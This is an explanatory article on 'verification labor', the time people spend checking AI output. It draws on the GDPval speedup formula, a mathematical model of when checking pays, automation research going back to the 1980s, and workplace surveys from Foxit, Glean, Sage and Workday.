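# Measuring the Time People Spend Checking AI Output

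## What checking AI output involves and why it goes unrecorded

Verification labor is the time and effort people spend finding out whether the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is correct and fit for use. Lawyers look up the cases cited in an AI-written brief, doctors compare an AI-drafted note with what the patient told them, and programmers review code that a model wrote. People need to check because generative AI can write false statements as fluently as true ones, and the person who hands over the work is still responsible for it. Engineers and psychologists studied a similar problem in control rooms and cockpits decades before chatbots existed. Accuracy scores and claims about how much time AI saves seldom include the time spent checking.

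### One brief, step by step

A financial analyst might have to write a one-page brief giving revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies, nine figures in all, from their quarterly filings. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), the independent researcher Solomon Lijo uses a brief of this kind as a thought experiment, with made-up times for what is ordinary work. Writing the brief by hand takes ninety minutes. An analyst who gets a draft from an AI model, checks it against the filings and fixes two wrong figures finishes in thirty-four minutes. A colleague who reads the same draft, likes it and sends it on finishes in six.

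Checking begins before any output exists. The analyst specifies the task (which companies, which quarter, how to define the margin) and waits for the draft. A first reading then exposes some faults. If the model has put one company's revenue in another company's row, for example, the same number appears twice on the page. Most wrong figures leave no such trace. Lijo planted single errors in briefs like this one and had an AI model review them with a limited number of lookups in the filings. The reviewer corrected 89% of the figures that belonged to another company. It corrected 44% to 67% of the other errors, depending on the kind: a figure from an older period, a year-to-date total in place of the quarter, two swapped digits, or a margin computed from the wrong numerator.

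So the analyst has to decide what to check, for example all nine figures or only the ones that seem odd. Lijo's AI reviewer caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. People would surely catch different shares, but they also have to choose how much of the page to leave unchecked.

The checker then opens the filing, finds the right statement and column, and confirms the units. This step differs in other jobs. In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2026) list consulting an expert and following up cited references alongside comparison with outside sources. For scientific work, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, add reproducing a result or running an experiment. They also warn that a citation does not establish a claim until someone has read the cited paper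 and found the evidence in it.

People can sometimes run a test instead of reading the output, but a passing test is easy to misinterpret. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) distinguishes an author's claim, what the computer runs, and the verdict the tool returns. A statistical script can give a correct result for the data it processed even when those data differ from the sample the author describes. Similarly, a proof assistant such as Lean is software that checks every step of a formal proof and guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms. A person must still read that statement and confirm that it expresses the intended theorem, though this takes far less time than reading the proof.

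The analyst's check turns up two wrong figures. To repair the brief, the analyst may type in the right numbers, ask the model again, or rewrite a sentence that drew a conclusion from a wrong figure. The repaired brief then needs another check before the analyst signs off, which means vouching for it to its readers.

*Checking time* is the minutes spent examining an output. It excludes prompting, waiting and *repair*, which is correcting, re-prompting or redoing the output after someone finds a fault. *Verification labor* includes checking time and the effort of working out what could be wrong. An *escaped defect* is an error that passes the check and reaches whoever uses the work. Lijo counts an error as a defect if the task's owner would send the work back because of it. The colleague who finished in six minutes let two defects escape. A real example is the A$440,000 report that Deloitte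 Australia prepared for the federal government. The firm formally apologised for the report because it contained multiple AI-generated errors (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025, *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*).

The twenty-eight minutes between the two analysts cover both checking and repair, and Lijo doesn't say how much went to each. In most workplaces, nobody could tell without watching the analyst's screen. The distinction matters because a more accurate model directly reduces repair time, while checking time may hardly change if the person still has to look at everything.

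### Why checking is a different job from producing

Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, divides the difficulty of checking AI output into cognitive, time and motivational burdens in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026).

Checking is mentally demanding, first because it has no clear stopping point. Someone writing the brief by hand is more or less done when all nine figures are in place, but someone checking it does not know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what form it might take. Feigh compares this to airport security screening, where inspectors miss rare threats more often than common ones. If the comparison holds for documents, a more accurate model leaves fewer errors but makes each remaining one easier to miss. Feigh also cites findings from psychology that people remember what they produced themselves far better than what they only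 read, according to a meta-analysis of 86 studies, and that they tend to believe text that is easy to read. A checker therefore starts out remembering the material less well than an author would, and mildly inclined to believe it.

Checking can also require reconstructing the reasoning behind the output. Someone reviewing a script has to rebuild the understanding its writer gained along the way before judging whether a deviation is harmless. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) asserts, without measuring it, that reviewing somebody else's 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing it. That can't be true of every task, since comparing nine numbers with a filing is plainly quicker than compiling them. The time needed seems to depend a lot on whether an independent reference exists and how fast the checker can reach it. Celik and Al-Hashimi point out that a brief answer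 can rest on an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material may be easy to assess. The checker's expertise also matters, since an expert may need only minutes to check a claim that takes a novice days.

A good automatic test helps with all this checking, but not with the earlier work of specifying the output. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats checking and specifying as separate kinds of human work, because being able to tell whether an output is correct doesn't mean knowing what the correct output would be.

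Checking AI output takes time because people have to correct each error they find and then check the draft again. Feigh cites research on AI suggestions in which people became less likely to fix a mistake as the work of fixing it grew. Some errors left in finished work may therefore be ones that somebody noticed but didn't fix.

Producing something motivates people with visible progress, whereas an hour of checking may establish only that nothing was wrong. In Lijo's experiment, an AI reviewer checked every line of 20 drafts and corrected nothing, and drafting plus review took 3.2 times as long as a stronger model working alone. The review improved none of those drafts, but clean checks are evidence about a system's reliability if someone records them. The drafting model produced 140 briefs across the whole experiment without an error of its own, which let Lijo put its error rate on this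 task below 2.1%, with 95% confidence. In ordinary work people rarely record clean checks, so the checks seem pointless to the worker. Feigh notes that people can grow less vigilant when automation usually performs well. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of experiments, found that this complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, as they do in most offices.

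### Responsibility without authority

The research on automation behind Feigh's account goes back to the 1980s. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that automating a process in an industrial plant may expand the problems with its human operator, who remains responsible for abnormal conditions. Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, extended this concern to machines that give advice.

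Woods, then at the Westinghouse research centre, imagined a computer consultant that prompts the user for data and returns a usually correct solution, which the user can accept or override. The user is responsible for the outcome, but Woods doubted that the authority to override was real in practice, because the consequences of overriding the machine and being wrong may be too serious. He called this a responsibility/authority double-bind and thought people might respond badly, either by rejecting every solution or by accepting solutions without deciding for themselves. He pointed out that people who refer a problem to a human specialist generally hand over both authority and responsibility, whereas the user of a machine remains responsible.

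He also asked how well people can tell a wrong machine answer from a right one, and found that very little was known. One plausible method is to solve the problem independently and compare the answers. For the analyst, that takes the full ninety minutes plus the comparison, so the machine saves no time. Filtering the machine's answers also takes expertise, which people get by doing the work the machine now does.

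Today's systems give the user more control than Woods's consultant did. The consultant directed the conversation and left the user to answer yes or no, but the analyst can question a draft, edit it or send it back with new instructions. The analyst still bears the consequences of the system's mistakes, however. Feigh compares the AI user to the supervisor of a very fast and polished intern who sounds equally sure of good and bad work and bears none of the consequences.

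A second AI system can already do the checking for some tasks. Lijo's reviewer, for example, caught every planted error once it was allowed nine lookups. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues that a machine check addresses correctness but not accountability, because high-stakes work needs a person who understands the content and accepts responsibility for its use. This is a persuasive reason to require a person's sign-off, but it is less helpful for deciding how long that person must spend checking first. Someone who trusts a well-tested automatic check might reasonably spend very few minutes.

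### Where the minutes disappear

The usual records leave out this work. Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, score the output. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which tests AI systems on freelance projects, does involve human checking. Its evaluators were to spend no more than 20 minutes on each project when judging whether the work was acceptable, but that limit is not part of a model's score. The evaluators also had a finished human version of each project to compare against, which people checking AI output at work almost never have. The benchmark's developers expect evaluation to take longer as AI deliverables get more complex.

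Software logs record the exchange with the model and little else. For *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken with and without AI. The average estimated time saving was about 80%. Anthropic says this figure might overstate the gains because it could not count the time people spend outside the conversation, including on validating Claude's work. For example, an analyst's chat might last four minutes, but the log would not include the time spent checking the answer against filings in another window.

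Copilot Assisted Hours, a metric Microsoft introduced after its 2024 survey of workplace AI, uses the same kind of data. A summary of an hour-long meeting counts as one assisted hour, and a search or a newly created document counts as six minutes. Microsoft based the six-minute figure on comparisons of work with and without its Copilot assistant, so it may already include some checking time. But the total goes up with every use, whether or not anyone checked the result.

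Asking people how much time they saved does not fully solve the problem. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) compared engineers' spending on AI agents with their survey answers. Among technical users, 51% said agents lowered their mental load and 31% said agents raised it. Mental load had almost no correlation with the hours they said they had saved (0.11, against 0.57 for their overall productivity rating). An engineer can report a large time saving and still be worn out. One wrote, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired."

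Timesheets record time by task, so when the analyst books thirty-four minutes to the client's brief, the entry doesn't separate checking from prompting. Where pay follows a fixed allocation of hours, the checking may not reach a timesheet at all. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written study materials in a university course, recommends that tutors check the material before students see it and that universities count this work in workloads. Otherwise it would become unpaid work in the "unrecorded margins" of insecure teaching contracts. The study also recommends logging the checking time and changes for each item, so that a decline in checking is visible before it affects students.

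Some of the checking falls to other people. When the six-minute colleague sends on a brief with two wrong figures, whoever finds them does the checking and probably the repair. Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of handoff in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, through interviews with 22 Microsoft employees and a survey of 1,534. One respondent wrote that "the bottleneck has shifted from generating to verifying". The researchers connect this to an older finding that office software can benefit one person by moving work to another who gains nothing from it. They also note that the recipient does not always learn that AI was involved. When the recipient doesn't know, the time is recorded as ordinary review, and even a firm that added up its checking hours would miss it. Accounting Today reports that the work moves between peers and up and down the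 hierarchy. *AI Debt* proposes measuring whole workflows because the person who saves time is often not the one who does the extra work.

The amount of time checking takes determines whether workers do it as a paid part of the job or fit it in around the job. Employers need this figure to work out *net time saved*, the time a task takes without AI minus all the human time it takes with AI. In *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, Tate and Yang (2026) warn that in the longer term, if expert reviewers resign, employers may replace them with junior staff who trust the output more and approve it faster. The work would then take less time, but its quality would fall. Buyers have the least information, because they cannot work out from a benchmark score and a count of assisted hours whether their own analysts will need six minutes or thirty-four to check each brief.

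## How checking time limits what AI can save

If an AI system drafts a report in five minutes and a person needs two hours to check it, the job takes at least two hours and five minutes, however good the draft is. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) worked out what this means for a wide range of office tasks, using OpenAI's benchmark of the same name. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote the benchmark's tasks based on their own work. For each task, other experts in the same occupation ranked unlabelled deliverables, one from a human professional and the others from AI systems.

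### From 90 times faster to 1.12 times

The speed analysis covers 220 of the tasks. The professionals who wrote them estimated that a person needs an average of 404 minutes (nearly seven hours) per task, and other experts reviewed the estimates. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, took about 4.5 minutes. That makes GPT-5 90 times faster, a ratio the researchers call "naive". Lijo points out that OpenAI announced a speedup of roughly 100 times.

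Before using the AI's deliverable, a professional has to review it, and has to do the task by hand if it isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore count:

expected time = model time + review time + (1 − win rate) × human time

The win rate is the share of cases in which the graders rated the AI deliverable better than the human one, which was 39% for GPT-5. The researchers assume that the professional redoes everything else from scratch. For review time they took the time their graders needed, which the grading software recorded as 109 minutes on average. With these numbers, the job takes:

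4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

The professional saves 44 of the 404 minutes the work takes without AI, which makes them 1.12 times as fast. Calculated the same way, the cost of the work falls by a factor of 1.18.

A professional who gets a bad draft could also keep asking for new ones until one is good enough. Each attempt takes 113.5 minutes, including generation and review, and succeeds 39% of the time. In the other 61% of cases, the professional starts again with the same expected total time, T, still ahead. So T = 113.5 + 0.61 × T, which gives T = 113.5 ÷ 0.39, or 291 minutes. That is 1.39 times as fast as working without AI.

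This derivation assumes that every new draft has the same 39% chance of success. If GPT-5 always failed at some tasks and always succeeded at others, a second try would not help. Patwardhan and colleagues worry instead that they may be penalising the AI too much, because a professional would adjust the prompt after a bad draft and review later drafts more quickly.

Whether a professional tries the model once or keeps trying, asking for a draft saves time only if the win rate is above 113.5 ÷ 404, or 28%. The older GPT-4o won 12.5% of the time. A professional who tried it once would work at 0.87 times the normal speed, and one who kept trying would take more than twice as long as without it.

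Even if an AI system had a win rate of 100%, people would still have to review its work. The job would take 113.5 minutes, so the speedup could not exceed 3.56 times. If the draft appeared instantly, the limit would be 3.7 times. The part of a job that a tool can't speed up limits the speedup of the whole, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law.

### Newer win rates

AI systems have improved a great deal since GPT-5, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from April 2026, reports GDPval results for several newer models. The table below applies the formula to these results, keeping GPT-5's generation time and the 109 minutes of review. The 2026 rates count ties as well as wins, while the GDPval paper's win rate counts only drafts rated better than the expert's. Including ties seems reasonable, since a draft as good as an expert's is presumably good enough to use.

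| AI model | Win rate | Speedup, one try | Speedup, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39.0% | 1.12 | 1.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | 1.64 | 2.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | 2.09 | 2.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 2.22 | 2.95 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 2.32 | 3.02 |
| A perfect model | 100% | 3.56 | 3.56 |

The win rate more than doubled between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and the time saved on an average task rose from 44 minutes to about 230. Review grew from 30% to 62% of the time still spent on a task. Faster review would now help about as much as a better model. At GPT-5.5's win rate, halving the review time would bring the speedup to 3.4, close to what a perfect model would achieve with the full review.

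The formula is harder to apply to more recent models because it needs a rate of acceptable work. The results tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page from September 2026, have no GDPval row. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, runs its own version of the benchmark and put Astra about 45 points below OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But those are Elo points, a rating scale borrowed from chess, and don't give the rate the formula needs.

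The speedup also depends on what the professional will accept. *GDPval* graders judged which deliverable was better. Other benchmarks set a pass mark, and AI systems do much worse on them. *GDP.xlsx* (2026) tests AI systems on professional spreadsheets. The best of 20 configurations passed 38.3% of attempts, and the median passed 19.3%. With GDPval's times, those rates would give speedups of 1.11 and 0.92, so the median configuration would slow the professional down. These speedups are only illustrations, because checking a spreadsheet may take much more or less than the 109 minutes assumed here.

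A more lenient professional would save more time. Patwardhan and colleagues had experts re-examine the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the human ones. The most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the professional redid only the deliverables with those two ratings, the one-try speedup for GPT-5 would be about 2.2 instead of 1.12.

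Lijo also points out that the formula counts a full redo for every rejected draft, while an analyst who finds two wrong figures in a brief would correct only those. If repairs took no time, GPT-5's speedup would reach the ceiling of 3.56. Lijo therefore concludes that the data support only a range of 1.12 to 3.56.

### What the 109 minutes leave out

The review time is an estimate based on grading, which differs from checking work before using it. GDPval's graders read at least two deliverables and wrote detailed reasons for their ranking, which takes longer than reading one. But they only had to decide which deliverable was better. Someone who has to sign the work might look for every wrong number, which could take longer than grading.

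Human work also needs review, whether by the professionals who produce it or by their supervisors. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they left this review out, and that the human deliverable might itself be unsatisfactory. If a supervisor spent the same 109 minutes checking each deliverable made by hand, the unaided job would take 513 minutes, the one-try speedup with GPT-5 would be 1.20, and the ceiling would rise to about 4.5. So in organisations that check their employees' work, part of the apparent burden of checking AI already exists.

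The researchers also say they did not account for catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. Experts labeled roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures catastrophic, or a little under 2% of all its deliverables. The formula assumes that the reviewer catches every one. If reviewers missed them all, and each took 40 hours to fix, the repairs would use up the whole 44-minute saving. A reviewer can reduce the damage by spending longer on each draft, but that also reduces the saving.

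### How much checking pays

GDPval's formula has a fixed review time. In practice a person decides when to stop, and Lijo built a mathematical model of that decision. It starts from a draft that contains a defect with probability *q*. If there is a defect, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes of checking is:

1 − e^(−V/κ)

Here κ (kappa) is the average time a checker takes to find a defect when one exists. If κ is 5 minutes, the checker finds 63% of defects within 5 minutes, 86% within 10 and 95% within 15, with fewer found in each minute than in the one before. The formula comes from a 1946 report by B. O. Koopman for the US Navy on searching for targets. It describes someone who searches steadily without knowing where to look.

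A defect that the checker finds takes *R* minutes to repair. An escaped defect takes up *c* minutes later, often of someone else's time, and *c* is greater than *R*. Lijo's worker chooses *V* to minimize the total of all these minutes.

One more minute of checking is useful only if the draft has a defect that the worker has missed so far. After *V* minutes, the probability of this is q × e^(−V/κ). If so, the chance of finding the defect in the next minute is about 1/κ, and finding it saves *c* − *R* minutes. The worker should keep checking only while the product of these three terms is more than one minute.

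This rule has two consequences. Before any checking, *V* is zero, so the first minute pays only if the error rate is higher than a threshold, which Lijo writes as q†:

q† = κ/(c − R)

Above the threshold, the best checking time is:

V* = κ ln(q/q†)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Lijo's example has κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, so that an escaped defect costs ten hours to sort out. The threshold is then 5 ÷ 590, or 0.85%.

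The worker should check for 5 × ln(11.8), or 12.3 minutes, if the AI model gets 10% of drafts wrong, but only 5 × ln(1.18), or about 50 seconds, if it gets 1% wrong.

The better model saves 11.5 minutes per draft, but 0.85% of all drafts go out with defects in both cases. Of 1,000 drafts from the weaker model, 100 are defective, and a checker who spends twelve minutes on each draft finds about 91 or 92 of them. Of 1,000 drafts from the better model, 10 are defective, and a checker who spends fifty seconds on each draft finds one or two.

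The worker stops checking when the chance that an undiscovered defect remains has fallen to 0.85%, because further checking is then no longer worth the time. A better model's drafts start closer to that threshold, so the worker spends less time checking, but no fewer defects escape. Fewer escape only once the model's error rate is below 0.85%, when the worker doesn't check at all and every error in the drafts goes out.

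This also means that accuracy scores are a poor guide to checking time. Cutting the error rate tenfold saves κ × ln 10, here 11.5 minutes, as long as the stakes are high enough for checking to remain worthwhile. Going from 90% to 99% accuracy therefore saves as much time as going from 99% to 99.9%, even though the first gain is nine percentage points and the second is 0.9.

Better source links would make errors easier to find. If they halved κ to 2.5 minutes, the threshold would also halve, to 0.42%. With the 10% model, checking time would fall from 12.3 to 7.9 minutes, and only about four drafts in 1,000 would have defects that the worker missed. With the 1% model, the worker would check for about two minutes instead of fifty seconds, because each minute of checking would find more errors. A buyer who cares about errors in finished work may therefore benefit more from a system whose output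 is easy to check than from one with a slightly higher score.

### Over-trust and the clock

All this assumes the worker knows the model's error rate. A worker who over-trusts the model believes this rate is lower than it is. The table shows Lijo's example for workers who know the true rate and for one who believes a model with a 10% error rate errs only 1% of the time. The last column adds up checking, repair and the later cost of escaped defects.

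| True error rate | Rate the worker believes | Checking time | Defective drafts that escape, per 1,000 | All costs, per draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 12.3 min | 8.5 | 18.3 min |
| 1% | 1% | 0.8 min | 8.5 | 5.9 min |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | none | 5 | 3.0 min |
| 10% | 1% | 0.8 min | 85 | 51.8 min |

The over-trusting worker finishes about twelve minutes sooner than a worker who knows the 10% rate, which looks like skill with the tool on a timesheet, but sends out ten times as many defective drafts. Once the time lost to those defects is counted, the over-trusting worker uses 33.5 more minutes of the organisation's time per draft. Any measure of net time saved that stops when the worker hands over the draft will therefore make over-trusting workers look more productive.

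Overestimating a model's error rate does less harm than underestimating it. A worker who thinks a model errs ten times more often than it does loses only 7 minutes per draft, all to unnecessary checking. Someone unsure of the error rate should therefore lean towards a high estimate, at least when the loss from an escaped defect is as large as in this example.

### The price of an escaped defect

A manager comparing two ways of working has to weigh time saved against errors, and the number of minutes it is worth taking to avoid an error differs between a board paper and an internal memo. Lijo doesn't set that number, but calculates the value at which the decision changes. This *break-even defect cost* is the time saved per task, in minutes, divided by the increase in the share of finished work with a defect. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three more defective pieces of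 work in every hundred, the break-even defect cost is 18 ÷ 0.03, or 600 minutes. The tool is worth using if a defect takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later. Health economists compare treatments in the same way, using money instead of minutes and health instead of defects.

In the thought experiment, the analyst who checks nothing saves 28 minutes but sends out a defective brief that the other analyst would have corrected. If every unchecked brief were defective, skipping the check would save time only if sorting out each brief took less than 28 minutes. Sorting out a wrong revenue figure that a client had already seen would surely take longer.

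Lijo takes a real example from an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with management consultants. The task looked like ordinary consulting work, but GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI averaged 37.7 minutes, and 84.5% answered correctly. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting averaged 26.2 minutes, and 60.0% answered correctly. The AI saved 11.5 minutes but raised the share of wrong answers by 24.5 percentage points, which gives a break-even cost of 47 minutes. Consultants who had GPT-4 without the introduction averaged 30.9 minutes, and 70.6% answered correctly, which gives a break-even cost of 49 minutes.

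Using GPT-4 on this task, which took 38 minutes by hand, therefore saved time on average only if somebody could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 48 minutes. Clients who act on bad advice usually lose more than that, and Lijo doubts that many would accept the trade-off.

The consultants' results look like over-trust, but Lijo warns against being confident in that explanation. Participants in an experiment lose little by being wrong, and people with little to lose would check less even if they knew exactly how accurate the AI was. An experiment that told people the AI's error rate, or varied the consequences of a wrong answer, could distinguish between these explanations.

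### Which results depend on the assumptions

Calculating the break-even defect cost requires no theory, only measured times and an audit of the finished work in both groups. The limit on speedup requires no theory either, because it follows from adding up minutes. Lijo proved that over-trust leads to less checking and at least as many escaped defects, whatever the relation between checking time and finding errors.

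The exact numbers are less robust because they depend on the assumption that each further minute of checking is equally likely to find a remaining defect. When Lijo tried curves on which errors get harder or easier to find as the search goes on, checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate, and the share of escaped defects changed as the AI improved.

If the worker stops at the first defect instead of reading to the end, the escape rate is 0.60% for a model that errs 30% of the time and 0.84% for one that errs 2% of the time, so slightly more errors escape when the model is better.

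In some jobs, a checker can also check everything. The AI reviewers in Lijo's own experiment could check all nine figures in a brief, and when they did, no error got through. The steady 0.85% applies to work where a checker can always look further, such as a long contract or a piece of software.

κ might not stay fixed either. Rare errors can be harder to notice, as the comparison with airport security screening suggests. Suppose the model's error rate fell from 10% to 1% but finding an error took twice as long, raising κ from 5 to 10 minutes. The threshold would rise to 1.7%, so the worker would stop checking, and 1% of drafts would go out defective, more than the 0.85% that escaped with the worse model.

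Lijo's model also leaves out false alarms and drafts with several errors, and it treats every repair as successful. Nobody has tested its predictions on people; the experiment involved only AI reviewers. The model takes *c* as known, but few organisations could say what an escaped defect costs them.

### Does checking get cheaper too?

The worker who decides how long to check often doesn't bear the consequences of missed errors. Suppose a worker bears only a tenth of the 600 minutes lost to each one. That worker acts as if *c* were 60, which raises the error rate above which checking is worthwhile to 5 ÷ 50, or 10%. If the model errs 10% of the time, the worker has no reason to check, and 100 defective drafts in 1,000 go out instead of 8 or 9.

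Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy on this gap. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities.) They give every task two costs. The cost to automate it is the task's complexity divided by the available computing power and knowledge, so it falls as companies build more data centres. The cost to verify it is:

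expert's wage × feedback time ÷ expert's experience

Feedback time is how long it takes to find out whether an output was right, from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for an investment. Catalini and colleagues include this wait because the expert remains responsible for the outcome until then. More computing power doesn't reduce anything in this second formula. The set of tasks that AI can do cheaply therefore grows faster than the set that people can afford to check, and Catalini and colleagues expect firms to use AI without proper checking for tasks that are in the first set but not the second.

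Hiring better experts may not solve this, because experienced checkers work faster but also earn more. If, for example, checking speed rises in proportion to experience but pay rises with its 1.5th power, an expert with twice the experience costs about 41% more per check. The supply of good checkers may also shrink while demand grows, if AI takes over the work that trains them, as Woods's argument implies.

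Some evidence fits the first half of the argument. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (December 2026) reports that business users' requests to large reasoning models tripled within seven months. Firms are very unlikely to have tripled their experts' hours in that time. But many requests are steps in a longer job and produce nothing that a person needs to check separately, so the checking burden has probably grown less than threefold.

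The second half of the claim, that checking stays time-consuming, faces several counterexamples. A programmer can run a thousand automatic tests in seconds. With proof assistants such as Lean, people have to read only the statement of a theorem. Catalini and colleagues accept such cases and call them "easy verification". In their framework, however, a check that becomes measurable, such as passing a test, no longer counts as verification and is classed as work that machines do. This makes their central claim partly true by definition, because it excludes any kind of checking that becomes quick. The claim is much more plausible when limited to checks that nobody has managed to automate.

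AI systems that check other AI systems are a harder test of the claim that checking time limits savings. Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automatic grader for GDPval that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The grader is faster and cheaper than an expert, who takes over an hour per comparison. But it predicts which of two deliverables an expert would prefer rather than finding errors in them, and Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider it a full substitute for experts. Catalini and colleagues add that if the checker and the author share the same blind spots, both will miss the same errors, and the checks will look better than they are. The 66% agreement rate doesn't show whether this happens, since two graders can agree often and still make the same mistakes.

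AI systems can also inspect their own work before handing it over. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to turn its documents into images and look at them, the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared. The share of slide files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the win rate rose by five percentage points. In the formula, that increase is worth about 20 minutes per task. However, a person would see most of these faults at a glance, so preventing them saves much more repair time than checking time. Inspecting an image of a financial model wouldn't reveal a wrong assumption in it.

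Clearer output may also make checking quicker. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra quotes a manager at the trading firm Jane Street, who says the model's communication is easier for developers to follow. The quotation includes no measurement of time saved, and text that reads well also tends to be persuasive.

Whether checking becomes the bottleneck depends on the combined effect of these changes. In Lijo's example, a model that errs a tenth as often cuts checking from 12.3 minutes per draft to 0.8, so the same people could check about fifteen times as many drafts. If the number of drafts grew by less than that, checking would take up less of the working day. But the share of drafts that are defective and get past checking would still be 0.85%, so with fifteen times as many drafts, fifteen times as many defective ones would reach clients and colleagues. Catalini and colleagues' worry applies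 even if checking gets much faster, unless errors also become easier to find or the people who let them through bear more of the consequences.

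## What workers report in surveys

Calculating the net time AI saves requires knowing how long workers spend checking its output. Most published figures for checking time are *self-reports*, in which workers estimate their own hours for a survey. Software companies paid for most of the surveys from 2025 and 2026. Estimates from these surveys range from just over one hour a week to almost thirteen, largely because the companies counted different things.

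### Subtracting checking from savings

The simplest calculation takes the hours people say AI saves and subtracts the hours they spend checking it. Foxit, a company that makes PDF software, did this in *Research Finds 89% of Executives Say AI Boosts Productivity* (2026). The polling firm Sapio Research surveyed 1,000 desk workers and 400 senior executives in the United States and the United Kingdom. Per week, on average:

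- Executives saved 4.6 hours (4 hours 36 minutes) and spent 4 hours 20 minutes checking, a gain of 16 minutes.
- Desk workers saved 3.6 hours (3 hours 36 minutes) and spent 3 hours 50 minutes checking, a loss of 14 minutes.

TechRadar's *How much time is AI really saving your workers?* misreported the second result as a gain of 14 minutes for workers. A Foxit executive correctly describes it as a loss in *The verification economy is redefining productivity*, on the same site.

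The 14-minute loss is too small to show whether workers lost or gained time. Foxit rounded the savings to the nearest tenth of an hour and apparently rounded the checking time to the nearest ten minutes, so the loss before rounding could have been anywhere from 6 to 22 minutes. People's estimates of their working week are surely off by more than that.

It is also unclear whether the workers had already subtracted the time they spent checking. Someone who says AI saves them 3.6 hours a week may mean that the whole job, including the checking, now takes 3.6 hours less. In that case Foxit subtracted the checking time twice, and the net saving is 3.6 hours. Foxit's release doesn't give the wording of the question. It does report that 79% of the desk workers felt more productive, which would be odd if they were losing time but makes sense if 3.6 hours was already the net figure. They may also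 have felt more productive because they remembered how quickly a draft appeared and forgot the time they spent on it afterwards.

### What the hours include

Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues separated checking from other kinds of work more carefully in *The Work AI Index 2026*. They produced it for the Work AI Institute, which the workplace-search company Glean sponsors. Between December 2025 and January 2026 they surveyed 6,000 people who work full time, mostly on computers: 3,000 in the United States, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and 1,500 in Australia. The respondents said that AI saved them about 11 hours a week, and that they spent 6.4 hours a week on what the researchers call *botsitting*, the work of making AI usable. The 6.4 hours consist of:

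- 2.3 hours giving AI systems background information
- 2.2 hours supervising their output
- 1.7 hours debugging
- 0.2 hours on other tasks, such as cleaning up and switching tools

Only the 2.2 hours of supervision resemble checking time, because debugging is mostly fixing errors and people supply background information before there is any output to check.

A survey for Zapier, which sells software that automates office tasks, mostly measured time spent fixing AI output rather than checking it. The research firm Centiment questioned 1,100 American AI users at companies with at least 250 employees on 13 and 14 November 2025. Boulette (2026) reports in *Most workers spend 3+ hours per week cleaning up AI workslop* that respondents spent an average of 4.5 hours a week revising or redoing AI output, and that 11% spent ten hours or more.

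The highest figure, an average of 12.9 hours a week, comes from *The Emerging Economics of Agentic AI in the Finance Function* (Permenter and Bindels, 2026). It is based on a February 2026 survey of 2,275 senior finance decision-makers, which the market-research company IDC conducted for Sage, a seller of accounting software. IDC asked how long respondents spent checking, validating or reconfirming outputs from "AI or automated systems". That wording could cover conventional programs, such as those that match invoices to payments, whose output finance departments were checking long before generative AI.

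Permenter and Bindels also warn that some respondents may have given their own hours and others the combined hours of several people. The distribution suggests that many gave combined hours. According to Sage's press release, *Finance leaders demand AI transparency as 71% reject unexplained decisions* (2026), 19% reported 30 hours or more. That group contributes at least 5.7 of the 12.9 hours (19% of 30). Few finance directors could spend 30 hours a week checking AI output and still do the rest of their job. The finance and accounting staff in Zapier's survey reported 4.6 hours, about a third of Sage's figure, even though Zapier's question included redoing the work.

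### Matching percentages that measure different things

Workday, which sells HR and finance software, published the most widely quoted figure, that rework takes up about 37% of the time AI saves workers. Hanover Research carried out the survey online in November 2025. The 3,200 respondents all worked at organisations with at least $100 million in annual revenue, and half were directors or more senior.

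According to the method section of Workday's *Beyond Productivity*, respondents estimated how much time they saved each week by using AI and how long they spent clarifying, correcting or rewriting poor AI output that they had received from other people. Workday took the midpoint of each answer range, added up the hours and divided the second total by the first to get 37%. That figure leaves out the time people spend checking and fixing their own AI output. Workday's summary doesn't mention this and describes the result as nearly four hours lost to "fixing its output" for every ten gained. Quartz repeated that description, so its readers would have assumed that people were correcting their own drafts.

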